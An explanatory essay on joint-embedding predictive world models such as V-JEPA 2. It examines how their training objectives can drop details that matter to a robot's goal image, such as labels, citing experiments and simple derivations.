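# When unpredictable details matter: text, identity, dice and small cues in world models that predict representations

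## World models that predict representations, and goals given as pictures

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, often given an action. Engineers build such models mainly for planning, so that a robot can compare the likely results of many movements before it makes one. Early visual world models predicted the future as pixels, and video generators still do. A newer family predicts a list of numbers that describes the next image instead of the image itself. Yann LeCun proposed this design, called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives an early plain-language account of it. A JEPA can leave out details that are hard to predict. Its designers consider this an advantage, but it becomes a problem when the robot's user cares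 about one of those details.

### Encoders, latents and prediction

The list of numbers is a latent, and the network that produces it from an image or a video is an encoder. "Latent space" is the space of all such lists. The largest encoder of the video model V-JEPA 2 (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, *V-JEPA 2*, 2025) has about a billion parameters. It divides a frame of 256 by 256 pixels into a 16 by 16 grid of patches and returns 1,408 numbers for each patch. These are patch latents; some other models return a single pooled latent for the whole image. One frame therefore becomes about 360,000 numbers, more than the roughly 197,000 colour values in the frame. If an encoder like this loses a detail, lack of room is probably not the reason. The details it keeps depend on how it was trained.

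Training needs no labels. Assran and colleagues collected more than a million hours of internet video, hid some patches of each clip, and passed the remaining patches through the encoder. The visible part is the context and the hidden part is the target. A second network, the predictor, receives the latents of the context together with markers for the positions of the hidden patches, and it outputs a prediction of the hidden patches' latents. A copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the latents to compare against. The quantity that training reduces is

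$$\| P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \|_1$$

where $x$ is the clip with patches missing, $y$ is the complete clip, $E$ is the encoder, $\bar{E}$ is its copy, $\Delta$ stands for the position markers and $P$ is the predictor. The bars with a subscript 1 mean the L1 distance: take the difference between each pair of corresponding numbers, ignore its sign, and add up the results. Only the hidden patches count. In a world model for a robot, the target is a future frame and the predictor also receives an action.

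Litman (2026), in *The Annotated JEPA*, compares JEPAs with pixel prediction using two image patches that show the same object but differ in hundreds of pixels because of lighting, texture or image compression. Each of those differences adds to the error of a model that predicts pixels, but they add almost nothing to a JEPA's error if its encoder maps both patches to nearly the same latent. An encoder is invariant to a detail if changing the detail leaves the latent unchanged.

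A pixel model has to match pixels fixed by the camera, but a JEPA has to match the output of an encoder that is still being trained. The error can therefore fall because the predictions improve, or because the encoder changes in a way that makes its latents easier to predict. LeCun's design also allows the predictor to take a latent variable z as an extra input, which represents whatever the context leaves undetermined. Varying z gives a range of possible futures. The robot model discussed below has no such input and returns one prediction for each action.

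### Collapse and probes

An encoder can make the target too easy to predict. If it returns the same list of numbers for every input, the predictor can reach zero error by returning that list, but the latents are useless because they carry no information about the input. Researchers call this collapse, and every JEPA needs some protection against it.

*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes implicit from explicit protections against collapse. V-JEPA 2 has the implicit kind. The weights of the copy $\bar{E}$ are a running average of the encoder's past weights, and a training step makes no adjustment through the target side of the loss, so it cannot directly pull the target toward the prediction. Explicit protections add a term to the training loss that forces latents to vary across inputs. VICReg, for example, keeps the variance of each component of the latent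 above a threshold and pushes the components to be independent of one another. SIGReg, which *LeJEPA* (2025) introduced to replace the running-average copy and similar devices, pushes the latents toward a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction.

With an explicit term the whole objective fits on one line. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), which follows *LeWorldModel* (2026) in training the encoder and the predictor together, writes it in essentially this form:

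$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname{mean} \| P(E(o_k), g(a_k)) - E(o_{k+1}) \|^2 + \lambda R(E)$$

Here $o_k$ is the observation at step $k$, $g(a_k)$ is an encoding of the action, $R$ is SIGReg and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The first term falls when the next latent is easy to predict from the current one. The second rises when the latents bunch together. Neither term depends on what a user will later want the robot to do, so preventing collapse doesn't ensure that the latents keep the information a planner needs. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports encoders that SIGReg had kept from collapsing but that still omitted physical information the planner needed.

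The training loss is a poor guide to such omissions. *OmniRAS* (2026), a study of models for surgical video, points out that because the target changes along with the encoder, the loss can fall without the latents becoming more useful. Researchers instead freeze the encoder, train a small model called a probe on its latents to answer one question, and count how often the answers are right. Assran and colleagues trained a four-layer probe on V-JEPA 2's latents to recognise actions in Something-Something v2, a standard video dataset, and it was right 77.3% of the time. Finer spatial information was harder to extract. When Mur-Labadia and colleagues trained a single linear layer to label every region of an image by the kind of thing it shows, V-JEPA 2's latents scored 24.4 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct regions. Their own encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, which is larger and learns from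 the visible patches as well as the hidden ones, scored 47.9.

A successful probe shows that the latent contains a fact in a form the probe can use. That fact may still not influence a robot's plan, because the planner usually doesn't use a probe and scores plans only by the distance between the predicted latent and the goal image's latent.

### Planning toward a goal image

V-JEPA 2 fills in missing parts of videos and does not use a robot's actions as input. To make a planner from it, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters, calling the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". They trained the predictor on under 62 hours of video from Droid, a collection of recordings of people steering a Franka robot arm by remote control. Each clip lasted four seconds, at four frames a second. Each frame came with seven numbers for the state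 of the arm's hand: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. An action is the change in those numbers from one frame to the next. The data included no task descriptions or labels for success or failure. The predictor learned to output the latent of the next frame, and also to predict two steps ahead by taking its own output as input.

A user sets the task with a goal image, a picture of the desired outcome. Planning then goes as follows.

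1. The encoder converts the current camera frame into one latent and the goal image into another.
2. The planner draws a batch of candidate action sequences at random from a Gaussian distribution.
3. For each candidate, the predictor computes the latent that the scene would have after those actions. If the sequence has several actions, each output becomes the input for the next step.
4. The planner scores each candidate by its latent cost, the distance between the predicted latent and the goal latent.
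5. It keeps the candidates with the lowest cost, shifts the mean and variance of the distribution to match them, and draws a new batch. After several rounds, the mean of the distribution is the plan.
6. The robot carries out the first action only. The camera takes a new frame and planning starts again.

The search inside this loop, in which each batch clusters more closely around the best of the previous one, is the cross-entropy method. It dates from the 1990s and has nothing to do with images in particular; it works wherever a program can score candidates cheaply. For V-JEPA 2-AC the score is

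$$\text{cost}(a_{1:T}) = \| P(a_{1:T}; s_k, z_k) - z_g \|_1$$

with $a_{1:T}$ the candidate actions, $s_k$ the present state of the arm, $z_k$ the latent of the present frame and $z_g$ the latent of the goal image. All 360,000 or so differences enter the sum with equal weight. The formula has no way to mark the cup as the point of the picture and the table as background, and any single patch supplies one 256th of the terms.

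The method is fast compared with the alternatives. Assran and colleagues planned one action ahead, with 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds per action on a single graphics card. They ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, an NVIDIA video generator that they had fine-tuned on Droid. Even with a tenth as many candidates, it took four minutes per action, so one attempt to pick up an object and put it down would take over an hour. Per candidate, Cosmos was about 150 times slower. This speed difference is a practical argument for predicting latents, whatever one thinks about unpredictable details.

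### What the robots did

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the Droid data. They ran each task ten times in each laboratory. For comparison, they fine-tuned Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations, on Droid as well. The average success rates follow.

| Task | Goal images | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 1 | 100% | 100% |
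| Grasp a cup | 1 | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| Reach while holding a cup | 1 | 75% | 15% |
| Reach while holding a box | 1 | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 3 | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 3 | 65% | 10% |

Cosmos, tested in only one laboratory, reached the target position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. It matched V-JEPA 2-AC at grasping the box, which both succeeded at in 20% of trials.

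These are good results for a system with no training on the tasks and no data from either laboratory, though it did have some human help. For pick-and-place, a person supplied three pictures: the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The planner switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked, because the model has to infer the directions of the arm's movements from the picture, and the robot's base is often out of frame.

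Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) removed some of that help in *RoboJEPA*. They kept the latent cost and the cross-entropy method but trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on about 2.9 million recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Given only a picture of the final state, the largest model grasped the object in 67% of trials, lifted it in 50%, and completed a pick-and-place in 27%. The 27% is not comparable with the 80% and 65% in the table, because those trials also used intermediate pictures.

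The choice of encoder mattered in both follow-ups. Mur-Labadia and colleagues repeated the cup tasks with the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder and the same predictor design. Successful grasps rose from six in ten to seven, and to eight when the planner looked eight steps ahead. The researchers attributed this to better depth information, but ten trials are too few to be reliable. Zholus and colleagues first used the V-JEPA 2 encoder and found that training often failed once the predictor passed a certain size. With V-JEPA 2.1, training scaled smoothly. In published tests, the two encoders are nearly equal at classifying actions and objects, but V-JEPA 2.1 is far better at estimating depth and labelling regions. Zholus and colleagues suspect that this local detail is what a robot's world model most needs, but they present this as a hypothesis because the encoders also differ in size and training.

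Some failures come from the planning method rather than the encoder. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) tested a fine-tuned V-JEPA 2-AC on harder tasks, where it succeeded in 24 of 120 trials. In one task, a cup blocked a drawer, so the arm had to move the cup before it could open the drawer. Latent distance is a bad guide to detours like this, and V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in only 3 of 20 trials. The paper's own planner, which starts from the same world model, succeeded in 12 of 20.

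Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, object more generally that people write the latent cost by hand after training, and that it doesn't reflect which coordinates of the latent matter for the task. They replaced it with a score derived from the predictor's own training objective. The score measures, roughly, how well the predictor can recover the goal latent from a noisy version of it, given the candidate actions. With the same predictor architecture, data and budget, a real robot arm completed 85 of 100 trials with this score and 60 with the hand-written distance. A better cost can evidently make better use of the same kind of latent, but because it is computed from latents, it cannot recover a detail that the encoder left out.

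### What a goal picture means

Someone might photograph a jar on a kitchen shelf and give the photograph to a robot as its goal. They want that jar, with that label, in that place, and don't care about the afternoon light or the crumbs beside it. The photograph records all of these things, but its latent keeps only what the encoder happened to preserve from its training, which ended before the photograph was taken. If two jars with different labels have the same latent, the planner will give fetching the wrong jar the same score as fetching the right one, however long it searches. If the latents differ only slightly, the light may affect the score more than the label does.

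Assran and colleagues acknowledge that a world model of this kind is limited by the information about the scene that its encoder puts into the latent. Tasks with a cup and a box barely test that limit, because the two objects differ plainly in shape. Tasks that depend on a label, a die or a warning light might test it much more. A person who supplies a goal picture intends only some of its details to matter, but the encoder's training has already determined which details can affect the plan. How often are these the same details?

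## The argument for leaving out what cannot be predicted

The case for JEPAs starts with details that hardly anyone would want in a goal picture. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), the position paper that set out the design, mentions the texture of a carpet, the leaves of a tree in the wind and the ripples on a pond. No model can predict these exactly in a video, at least not far ahead or without enormous computing resources, but a model that predicts latents can leave them out.

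### Carpets, leaves and ponds

Leaves and ripples are unpredictable because their motion is chaotic, so tiny differences in the air or water become large within a few seconds. A carpet stays still, but if the camera turns toward a part of the floor it hasn't filmed yet, no earlier frame contains the pattern there. LeCun made a similar point at the computer-vision conference ECCV in September 2026, according to Leiphone's Chinese report of the talk, *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. If a camera films the corner of a room, the next frame depends on whether someone walks in or the light changes, and the current frame doesn't contain that information.

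A model that has to predict unpredictable pixels may blur them. Suppose that a leaf is equally likely to move left or right. If training penalises the squared error of each pixel, the best prediction is the average of the two outcomes, which shows a faint leaf in both places. In *World Models*, his slides for an April lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) illustrates this blurring with two papers from 2016, one of them his own. Current video generators avoid the blur by showing one outcome, but French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports his complaint that they invent plausible details. A robot that only needs to know whether the path under a tree is clear gains nothing from an invented arrangement of leaves, but its planner still has to spend computation on it.

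Language models face a milder form of the problem, as LeCun and James Manyika of Google discuss in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation. Nobody can predict exactly which word comes next, but the number of possible words is finite, so a model can give each one a probability. LeCun considers doing the same for video frames mathematically intractable.

LeCun's best analogy is the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which gives the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and amount. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but the law doesn't include their individual positions and speeds, which nobody could measure and which aren't needed to calculate the pressure. He argues that finding the information that is useful for prediction, and eliminating the rest, is at the root of science and perhaps of intelligence.

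This is a serious argument, because physicists have successfully used descriptions that leave out unpredictable details for centuries, and a robot that tracked every leaf would never get anything done. But which details can be left out depends on the question, and the people who found the gas law already knew they wanted to describe pressure. The law gives the same pressure for a room full of air and a room with the same amount of carbon monoxide at the same temperature, so anyone who needs to know whether the gas is safe to breathe needs a different description.

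### Four criteria for training

LeCun's position paper turns the idea into four criteria. Write $x$ for the context, $y$ for the target, and $s_x$ and $s_y$ for their latents. Training should

1. maximise the information that $s_x$ contains about $x$;
2. maximise the information that $s_y$ contains about $y$;
3. make $s_y$ easy to predict from $s_x$;
4. minimise the information in the latent variable z, the extra input to the predictor.

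The first two criteria conflict with the third. An encoder that kept everything would satisfy the first two perfectly, but its latents would include every ripple on the pond, and the predictor would fail. A collapsed encoder, which gives every input the same latent, would meet only the third. As a compromise, LeCun wants an encoder that gives the same latent to as few different inputs as possible while keeping the latents predictable. A JEPA that meets the criteria therefore discards no more than it has to, which is a much better proposal than discarding details indiscriminately.

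It limits how much information is lost, though, and that is a poor measure of importance. The ripples on a pond take far more bits to describe than the word "poison" on a bottle, but the word usually matters more.

The fourth criterion concerns the predictor. With z included, the error for a context and a target is

$$\text{error}(x, y) = \min_{z} D\big(s_y, P(s_x, z)\big)$$

where $P$ is the predictor and $D$ measures the distance between two latents. The minimum means that the prediction counts as correct if any permitted value of z makes it match the target. This is generous, and LeCun uses a thought experiment to show how it can go wrong. If z has as many numbers as $s_y$, the predictor can ignore the context and copy z to its output. Some value of z will then match any target at all, the error is always zero, and the model has learned nothing. Designers therefore have to restrict z,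 for example by making it discrete, low-dimensional, sparse or noisy. If z can take only five values, the model can make at most five predictions from one context.

### Two places for an unpredictable detail

Under this scheme, the encoder can become invariant to a detail that the context doesn't determine, or z can represent it. LeCun regards this choice as an advantage over generators that use such a variable. They have to output the complete image, so whatever they can't predict has to come from z.

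His example is a video of a car approaching a fork in the road. The latents describe the car's position, orientation and speed, but omit the trees along the road and the texture of the sidewalk. The variable z is 0 if the car goes left and 1 if it goes right.

LeCun chooses which details to keep mainly by whether they matter to someone interested in the car, and predictability has little to do with it. He keeps the turn, though it is just as unpredictable as the ripples on the pond. He leaves out the trees, though they stand still and a model could predict many of them quite well from earlier frames. A botanist surveying roadside trees would keep the trees and leave out the turn.

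The position paper acknowledges that relevance depends on the task. Its full architecture includes a configurator, a module that would adjust the perception system to extract whatever the current task requires. However, none of the four criteria mentions a task, and the robot planners in the previous section had no configurator. V-JEPA 2-AC had a frozen encoder and no z, so it could neither learn to drop unpredictable details from the latents nor use z to account for them, and whatever its predictor couldn't predict remained as error.

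LeCun acknowledges the limitation in a passage on biasing a JEPA towards "useful" representations. The criteria lead to a trade-off between completeness and predictability, and the architectures of the encoder and predictor implicitly determine what counts as predictable and what the latents omit. He suggests adding prediction heads, small networks that take the predicted latent and learn to output variables known to be relevant to a class of tasks. This makes relevance part of training again, but someone has to know the relevant variables in advance and be able to get them from the data.

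The same paper lists seven sources of uncertainty, and only one is real randomness in the world. The others are chaos, unobservable parts of the scene, sensors that capture only partial information, latents that lack something the prediction needs, a model with too little representational power, and too little training data. So a detail that a person would find regular can be unpredictable for a particular model because its training videos rarely showed it, and the training loss doesn't distinguish such a detail from the leaves.

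### From "unpredictable" to "irrelevant"

The position paper mostly distinguishes irrelevant details from unpredictable ones, but not always. In the section on stacking JEPAs at several levels of abstraction, LeCun writes that a JEPA can eliminate "irrelevant details" to make its latents more predictable. Two sentences later, he calls the details that the encoder eliminates or z absorbs "unpredictable details".

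Later versions of the argument are shorter and distinguish less clearly between irrelevant and unpredictable details. In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, slides for a seminar at New York University that September, LeCun (2025) writes, "Irrelevant and unpredictable information is eliminated from the representation". This could mean only information that is both irrelevant and unpredictable, which would be harmless to remove, or it could mean everything irrelevant and everything unpredictable, including the turn at the fork. Other slides in the set still include z for the unknown part of the future, so LeCun still had a place for such details outside the representation.

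LeCun's wording in 2026 varies. In the Brown slides, he writes that JEPAs can "ignore irrelevant and unpredictable details in the data (e.g. noise)", and noise is a safe example. In the conversation with Manyika, he makes a stronger claim by leaving out relevance, saying the trick is to learn a representation "that eliminates the details you cannot predict". AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman, likewise describes its models as "ignoring unpredictable details".

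Other people go further than he does. In Live Science's *'World models' are the future of AI, but how do they work?*, a researcher argues that predicting latents makes it easier to learn only what is relevant to the task. This may be true if the designers give the model some information about the task, but it doesn't follow from latent prediction alone, because the four criteria would be the same for a robot that fetches jars and one that reads their labels.

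It would be unfair to hold slides to the standard of a paper, and LeCun's fork-in-the-road example shows he knows that unpredictable details can matter. It is more important whether the shortcut of treating them as unimportant works in practice. If the details JEPAs drop are nearly always ones people don't need, the loose wording does little harm.

### Image recognition without pixel prediction

The best-known evidence that this approach works comes from I-JEPA, a version for still images introduced in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023). During training, I-JEPA picks four target blocks in an image, each covering 15 to 20% of it, and a larger context block, from which it removes any overlap with the targets. The natural comparison is the masked autoencoder (MAE), which also hides parts of an image but learns to reconstruct their pixels.

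The researchers used a large vision transformer of the same size for both. For most tests, they froze the encoder and trained a linear probe to classify the images. In the test with 1% of the labels, they either did the same or also adjusted the encoder, depending on which worked better for each method. The numbers are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Test | I-JEPA | MAE |
|---|---|---|
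| ImageNet, all labels | 79.3 | 77.2 |
| ImageNet, 1% of labels | 73.3 | 71.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects and animals) | 87.5 | 77.3 |
| Places205 (kinds of place) | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| iNaturalist 2018 (species) | 47.6 | 32.9 |

I-JEPA beat MAE in every row after 300 passes through the training images, against 1,600 for MAE, and with less than a tenth of the computation. Its lead is modest on ImageNet but nearly 15 points on iNaturalist, where related species often differ only in small markings. That is surprising for a method that might be expected to blur fine detail. I-JEPA probably keeps the markings because they go together with the rest of the animal's body and so help to predict the hidden parts of the picture. Small details can be highly predictable from their surroundings, and training then favors keeping them.

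Letting designers choose which changes to an image the encoder should ignore also helped on this test. DINO and iBOT, which train on copies of each image altered by, for example, cropping or shifting the colours, scored 55.9% and 57.3% on iNaturalist with smaller networks. The I-JEPA researchers point out that different tasks require the encoder to ignore different changes, and report that I-JEPA did better than these methods at counting objects and estimating depth.

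I-JEPA still depends on such choices, though less directly. Its researchers found that the target blocks had to be fairly large for the latents to capture the content of the image well. Someone who hides large blocks is in effect deciding that the encoder should concentrate on what a large block has in common with its surroundings. Every test in the table is also about categories, such as the kind of animal or place, so the results don't show whether the latents identify the individual animal or preserve the words on a sign in the background.

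### What the theory shows

Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, tried to explain results like these. They analysed networks simple enough for exact mathematics, with several layers but no nonlinear operations, in a setting where JEPAs and masked autoencoders end up with similar representations. They found that JEPAs favour features with a high regression coefficient. For a feature with value $u$ in the context and $v$ in the target, the coefficient is

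$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(u, v)}{\operatorname{var}(u)}$$

which measures how much the target's value changes, on average, when the context's value changes by one unit. Take two features that both have a covariance of 0.8. If the first has a variance of 1, its coefficient is 0.8. If the second has a variance of 8, its coefficient is only 0.1, because most of its variation has no counterpart in the target. The JEPA's bias favours the first feature. Noise such as flicker or camera grain looks like the second.

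Littwin and colleagues call features with high coefficients "high-influence", meaning influence on the hidden part of the input. The coefficient doesn't depend on what anyone wants to use the feature for. Real encoders are also far from linear, so the result offers a plausible mechanism, but we can't use it to predict which details a model like V-JEPA 2 will lose.

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint‑Embedding vs Reconstruction*, analysed when latent prediction is provably better than reconstruction. Reconstruction recovers an original image from an altered copy, while latent prediction brings the latents of two altered copies together. Neither method finds the best representation, even with unlimited data, unless the alterations affect the irrelevant features of the data to some minimum degree. When those features are large, latent prediction needs a strictly weaker match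 between them and the alterations than reconstruction does, so it is more likely to work if the designer has only a rough idea of what to ignore.

That is an advantage for messy data, where lighting and background can account for most of the pixels. But the theorem assumes that there is a correct division into relevant and irrelevant features, and that the alterations partly reflect it. Designers choose views of the data that share the information they hope to capture, and *LeJEPA* describes this step as relatively intuitive. But designers of a general-purpose encoder have to choose before they know what its users will want.

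A third result suggests that randomness alone doesn't make a representation lose a detail. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) studied worlds whose underlying variables follow fixed rules, with random noise added at each step. They proved that LeJEPA recovers these variables, up to a linear transformation, for a broad class of such worlds. For example, the latent could keep the position of an object that jitters at random, because its present position is still a good predictor of the next one. Noisy changes of this kind are therefore less of a concern than details to which the context gives no clue at all.

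### The noisy television

Research on curiosity supports ignoring unpredictable things. Some game-playing agents receive a reward whenever they fail to predict the next observation, which encourages them to explore unfamiliar places. Once an agent can predict a place well, the reward disappears and it moves on. If the place contains a source of endless randomness, the agent's predictions never improve, so the reward never runs out and the agent has no incentive to move on. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a television that shows random images.

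*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that LeCun later used too, in which an agent that predicts pixels could stay curious about leaves in a breeze forever. The researchers tested how agents handle such distractions in the video game Doom by replacing 40% of the agent's view with white noise. An agent whose curiosity depended on errors in predicting pixels did badly at finding its goal, although it had managed the same task without the noise. Another agent made its predictions in a learned feature space, trained to identify the agent's own action from two successive frames. The noise didn't help identify the action, so the features could leave it out, and this agent still reached the goal.

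In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) then put a noisy television in a three-dimensional maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. This time the learned features didn't solve the problem. Agents took far longer to reach the goal with the television present, though some reached it consistently after enough training. The channel-changing action probably explains part of the difference, since the picture now depended on what the agent did, and features that track the effects of the agent's actions would tend to include it.

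These experiments strongly support LeCun's argument. The unpredictable content wasted capacity and also took over the agents' behaviour, and a representation that omitted it would have prevented this. But the television was worthless because the experimenters put random pictures on the screen and the goal elsewhere in the maze. If the screen had shown a newly chosen route to the goal in each episode, its content would have been just as hard to predict, and an agent that ignored it would have missed the most useful information in the maze.

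In most of the tasks that researchers have tested, most of the unpredictable detail was irrelevant, and models that ignored it learned faster or performed better. This is a good reason to build JEPAs, and it may be reason enough for tasks like picking up cups. But some unpredictable details do matter, and a good average over benchmark tasks doesn't show that a model can ignore them in every task. A pharmacist's robot that sorts otherwise identical bottles by their labels, for example, would have to use such details for every bottle.

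## How the training objective decides what is dropped

A JEPA's training loss does not account for relevance, so whether its representation keeps the label on a pharmacist's bottle can depend on seemingly unrelated choices, such as which parts of the training videos the designers hid.

### Predictable, controllable and relevant

Three properties of a detail are easy to confuse. A detail is predictable if the context narrows down its value in the target. It is controllable if the agent's actions can change it. It is relevant if the person who sets the goal would accept some of its values and reject others. The table gives examples for a robot that moves parcels.

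| | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Where a parcel on the bench will be a moment from now | Background noise that stays the same throughout a video |
| Unpredictable | The address on a side of the parcel that no frame has shown | The grain of the cardboard on that side |

LeCun's argument works well for the cardboard grain, which is unpredictable and unwanted. But the same training can also drop the address, and it can fill the latent with background noise because that noise is easy to predict.

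A detail can matter to an agent that has no control over it, as a traffic light does to a self-driving car. Methods that use controllability as a training signal can miss such details. According to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), an earlier method called Denoised MDP counted information as useful only if it was both controllable and related to the reward, so it tended to overlook uncontrollable things that affect the reward. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by treating controllability and relevance to the reward as separate axes.

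### A JEPA that kept the background and lost the dot

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, showed how a predictable but irrelevant detail can dominate a latent. They made a million short videos of a dot moving around a square and gave the predictor the dot's displacement at each step as the action. They then added background noise. In some videos the noise changed with every frame, and in others it stayed fixed throughout the video but differed between videos. After training, they used a linear probe to read the dot's position from the latents.

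With changing noise, the JEPAs ignored the background and the probe found the dot. With fixed noise they failed, even though the researchers had tuned the training settings separately for each noise level. A model that reconstructed pixels still did well with fixed noise up to one and a half times as bright as the dot.

The paper includes a short proof that an encoder can ignore the dot and still get a perfect score. Suppose the encoder copies pixel values of the noise into the latent, and the predictor returns its input unchanged. The next frame has the same noise, so the prediction error is zero. The noise differs between videos, so the latents vary enough to satisfy VICReg's variance term. The noise pixels are independent of one another, so the term that penalises correlations is zero as well.

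An encoder that kept the dot along with some of the noise could have scored about as well, because the actions determine where the dot goes. The loss hardly favored either encoding, and the noise was apparently easier to learn.

Another experiment in the paper separates predictability from controllability. Each video had one dot that followed the known actions, one that moved at random and one that stayed still. The table shows the typical error in locating each dot, as a fraction of the square's side. SimCLR also prevents collapse, by pushing the latents of different examples apart.

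| Training method | Dot moved by the actions | Dot moving at random | Still dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Recovering the action from two frames | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstructing pixels | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The dot moved by the actions was both controllable and fully predictable, yet the JEPAs located it no better than the random one. So a predictable detail can still be lost if something even steadier is available. The method that recovers the action, by contrast, kept the controllable dot and lost the still one.

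Sobal and colleagues suspect that a JEPA trained on dashboard-camera videos might similarly learn cloud patterns instead of how traffic behaves. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) cites a later case from the video game Pong, in which a JEPA world model encoded the slowly changing score but suppressed the fast-moving ball.

### What the loss rewards

A short derivation explains these results. Write $s$ for the latent of the context and $t$ for the latent of the target, and suppose for now that the encoder is fixed and the loss is the squared error. For each value of $s$, let $m(s)$ be the average of all the target latents that occur with it. Then

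$$\operatorname{mean}\|P(s) - t\|^2 = \operatorname{mean}\|P(s) - m(s)\|^2 + \operatorname{mean}\|t - m(s)\|^2$$

The cross term is zero because the differences $t - m(s)$ average to zero for every $s$. The predictor affects only the first term on the right, and the best predictor makes that term zero by returning $m(s)$. The loss then equals the second term, which is the variance of the target latent that remains once the context latent is known.

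Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, compare this leftover variance with the smallest value it could have:

$$\operatorname{mean}\operatorname{Var}(t \mid s) \;\geq\; \operatorname{mean}\operatorname{Var}(t \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the context. The encoder computes $s$ from $x$, so $s$ can't contain more information about the target than $x$ does. The two sides are equal when $s$ keeps everything in $x$ that helps predict the average target latent. The same reasoning applies to V-JEPA 2, which uses the L1 distance, although the best prediction is then a median and the leftover spread takes a different form.

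An encoder can reduce the leftover variance in two ways. It can keep more of what the context reveals about the target, which lowers the left side toward the right. It can also change $t$ by omitting from the latent whatever the context doesn't determine, which lowers the right side too. V-JEPA 2's running-average copy of the encoder only delays this second effect, because the copy soon stops representing any detail the encoder has dropped.

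Xie and Alanwar tested this account by changing only the shape of the hidden area. They trained small I-JEPA models on images from 100 categories, always hiding the same number of patches. A linear probe then classified the images, and a second probe predicted a reduced version of each patch's pixels. The pixel predictions were scored in decibels, where a higher score means a closer match to the original.

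| Hidden area | Images classified correctly | Pixel probe |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered patches | 40.8% | 20.3 dB |
| Strips one patch tall | 40.3% | 18.9 dB |
| Four blocks | 64.3% | 18.7 dB |
| Two blocks | 65.3% | 18.2 dB |

If the hidden patches are scattered, each has visible neighbours, and the predictor can predict much of a patch by continuing its neighbours' edges and colours. The encoder can therefore keep such fine detail without adding much prediction error. In the middle of a large hidden block, the visible patches are too far away for this, so the predictor can't predict the exact pixels, though it can often still predict the kind of object.

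Xie and Alanwar scored each mask by how much of the image's large-scale structure it hides that can't be filled in from the surroundings. Across eight mask shapes, higher scores correlated with better classification (rank correlation 0.714) and worse pixel recovery (−0.905). A mask that only made the task harder would have moved both results in the same direction. Strips were an exception because they lost pixel detail without improving classification, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

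The models trained on large blocks had pixel detail at first and then lost some of it. After 100 passes through the images, the four-block model scored 20.8 dB, slightly more than the scattered-patch model. By the end of training, it had lost about 2 dB, while its classification score had risen from 58.9% to 64.3%.

A further test shows that much of the mask's effect depends on the encoder being able to change its own target. When a frozen encoder supplied the targets, scattered patches gave 67.3% and four blocks gave 68.8%. With the usual moving target on the same type of hardware, scattered patches gave 42.1% and four blocks gave 61.2%.

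These results all come from small networks, and the pixel probe averages over whole images, so it can't show whether a representation would keep a word on a sign. The results do show that the same training can make a representation capture categories better and detail worse, and that the designer's choice of mask affects the balance.

### A parcel with four features

An invented example shows how leftover variance determines which detail is dropped. A parcel has a position, a size, an address label and a cardboard grain. Each is a single number with a variance of 1, and the four are independent. The encoder is linear, and the anti-collapse term requires every slot in the latent to have a variance of 1 and be uncorrelated with the others. If $R^2$ is the fraction of a feature's variance that the context predicts, keeping that feature adds its leftover variance, $1 - R^2$, to the prediction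 loss.

| Feature | $R^2$ | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Size | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Address label | 0 | 1 |
| Cardboard grain | 0 | 1 |

If the latent has two slots, keeping position and size gives a loss of 0.3, compared with 1.1 for position and the label, so training drops the label. Mixing a little of the label into one of the slots doesn't help, because the loss for a mixture is no lower than a weighted average of the losses for its parts.

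With four slots, the encoder keeps everything, and the total loss is 2.3. A bigger latent may not save the label on real cardboard, though, because the grain takes far more than one number to describe. Suppose there are 100 slots and 1,000 grain features. Position and size take two slots, which leaves 98 for the label and the grain. Each of those 1,001 features adds 1 to the loss if kept, so the total is 98.3 whichever 98 the encoder keeps, and swapping the label for a grain feature doesn't change it. If the encoder chose among them at random, it would keep the label about one time in ten.

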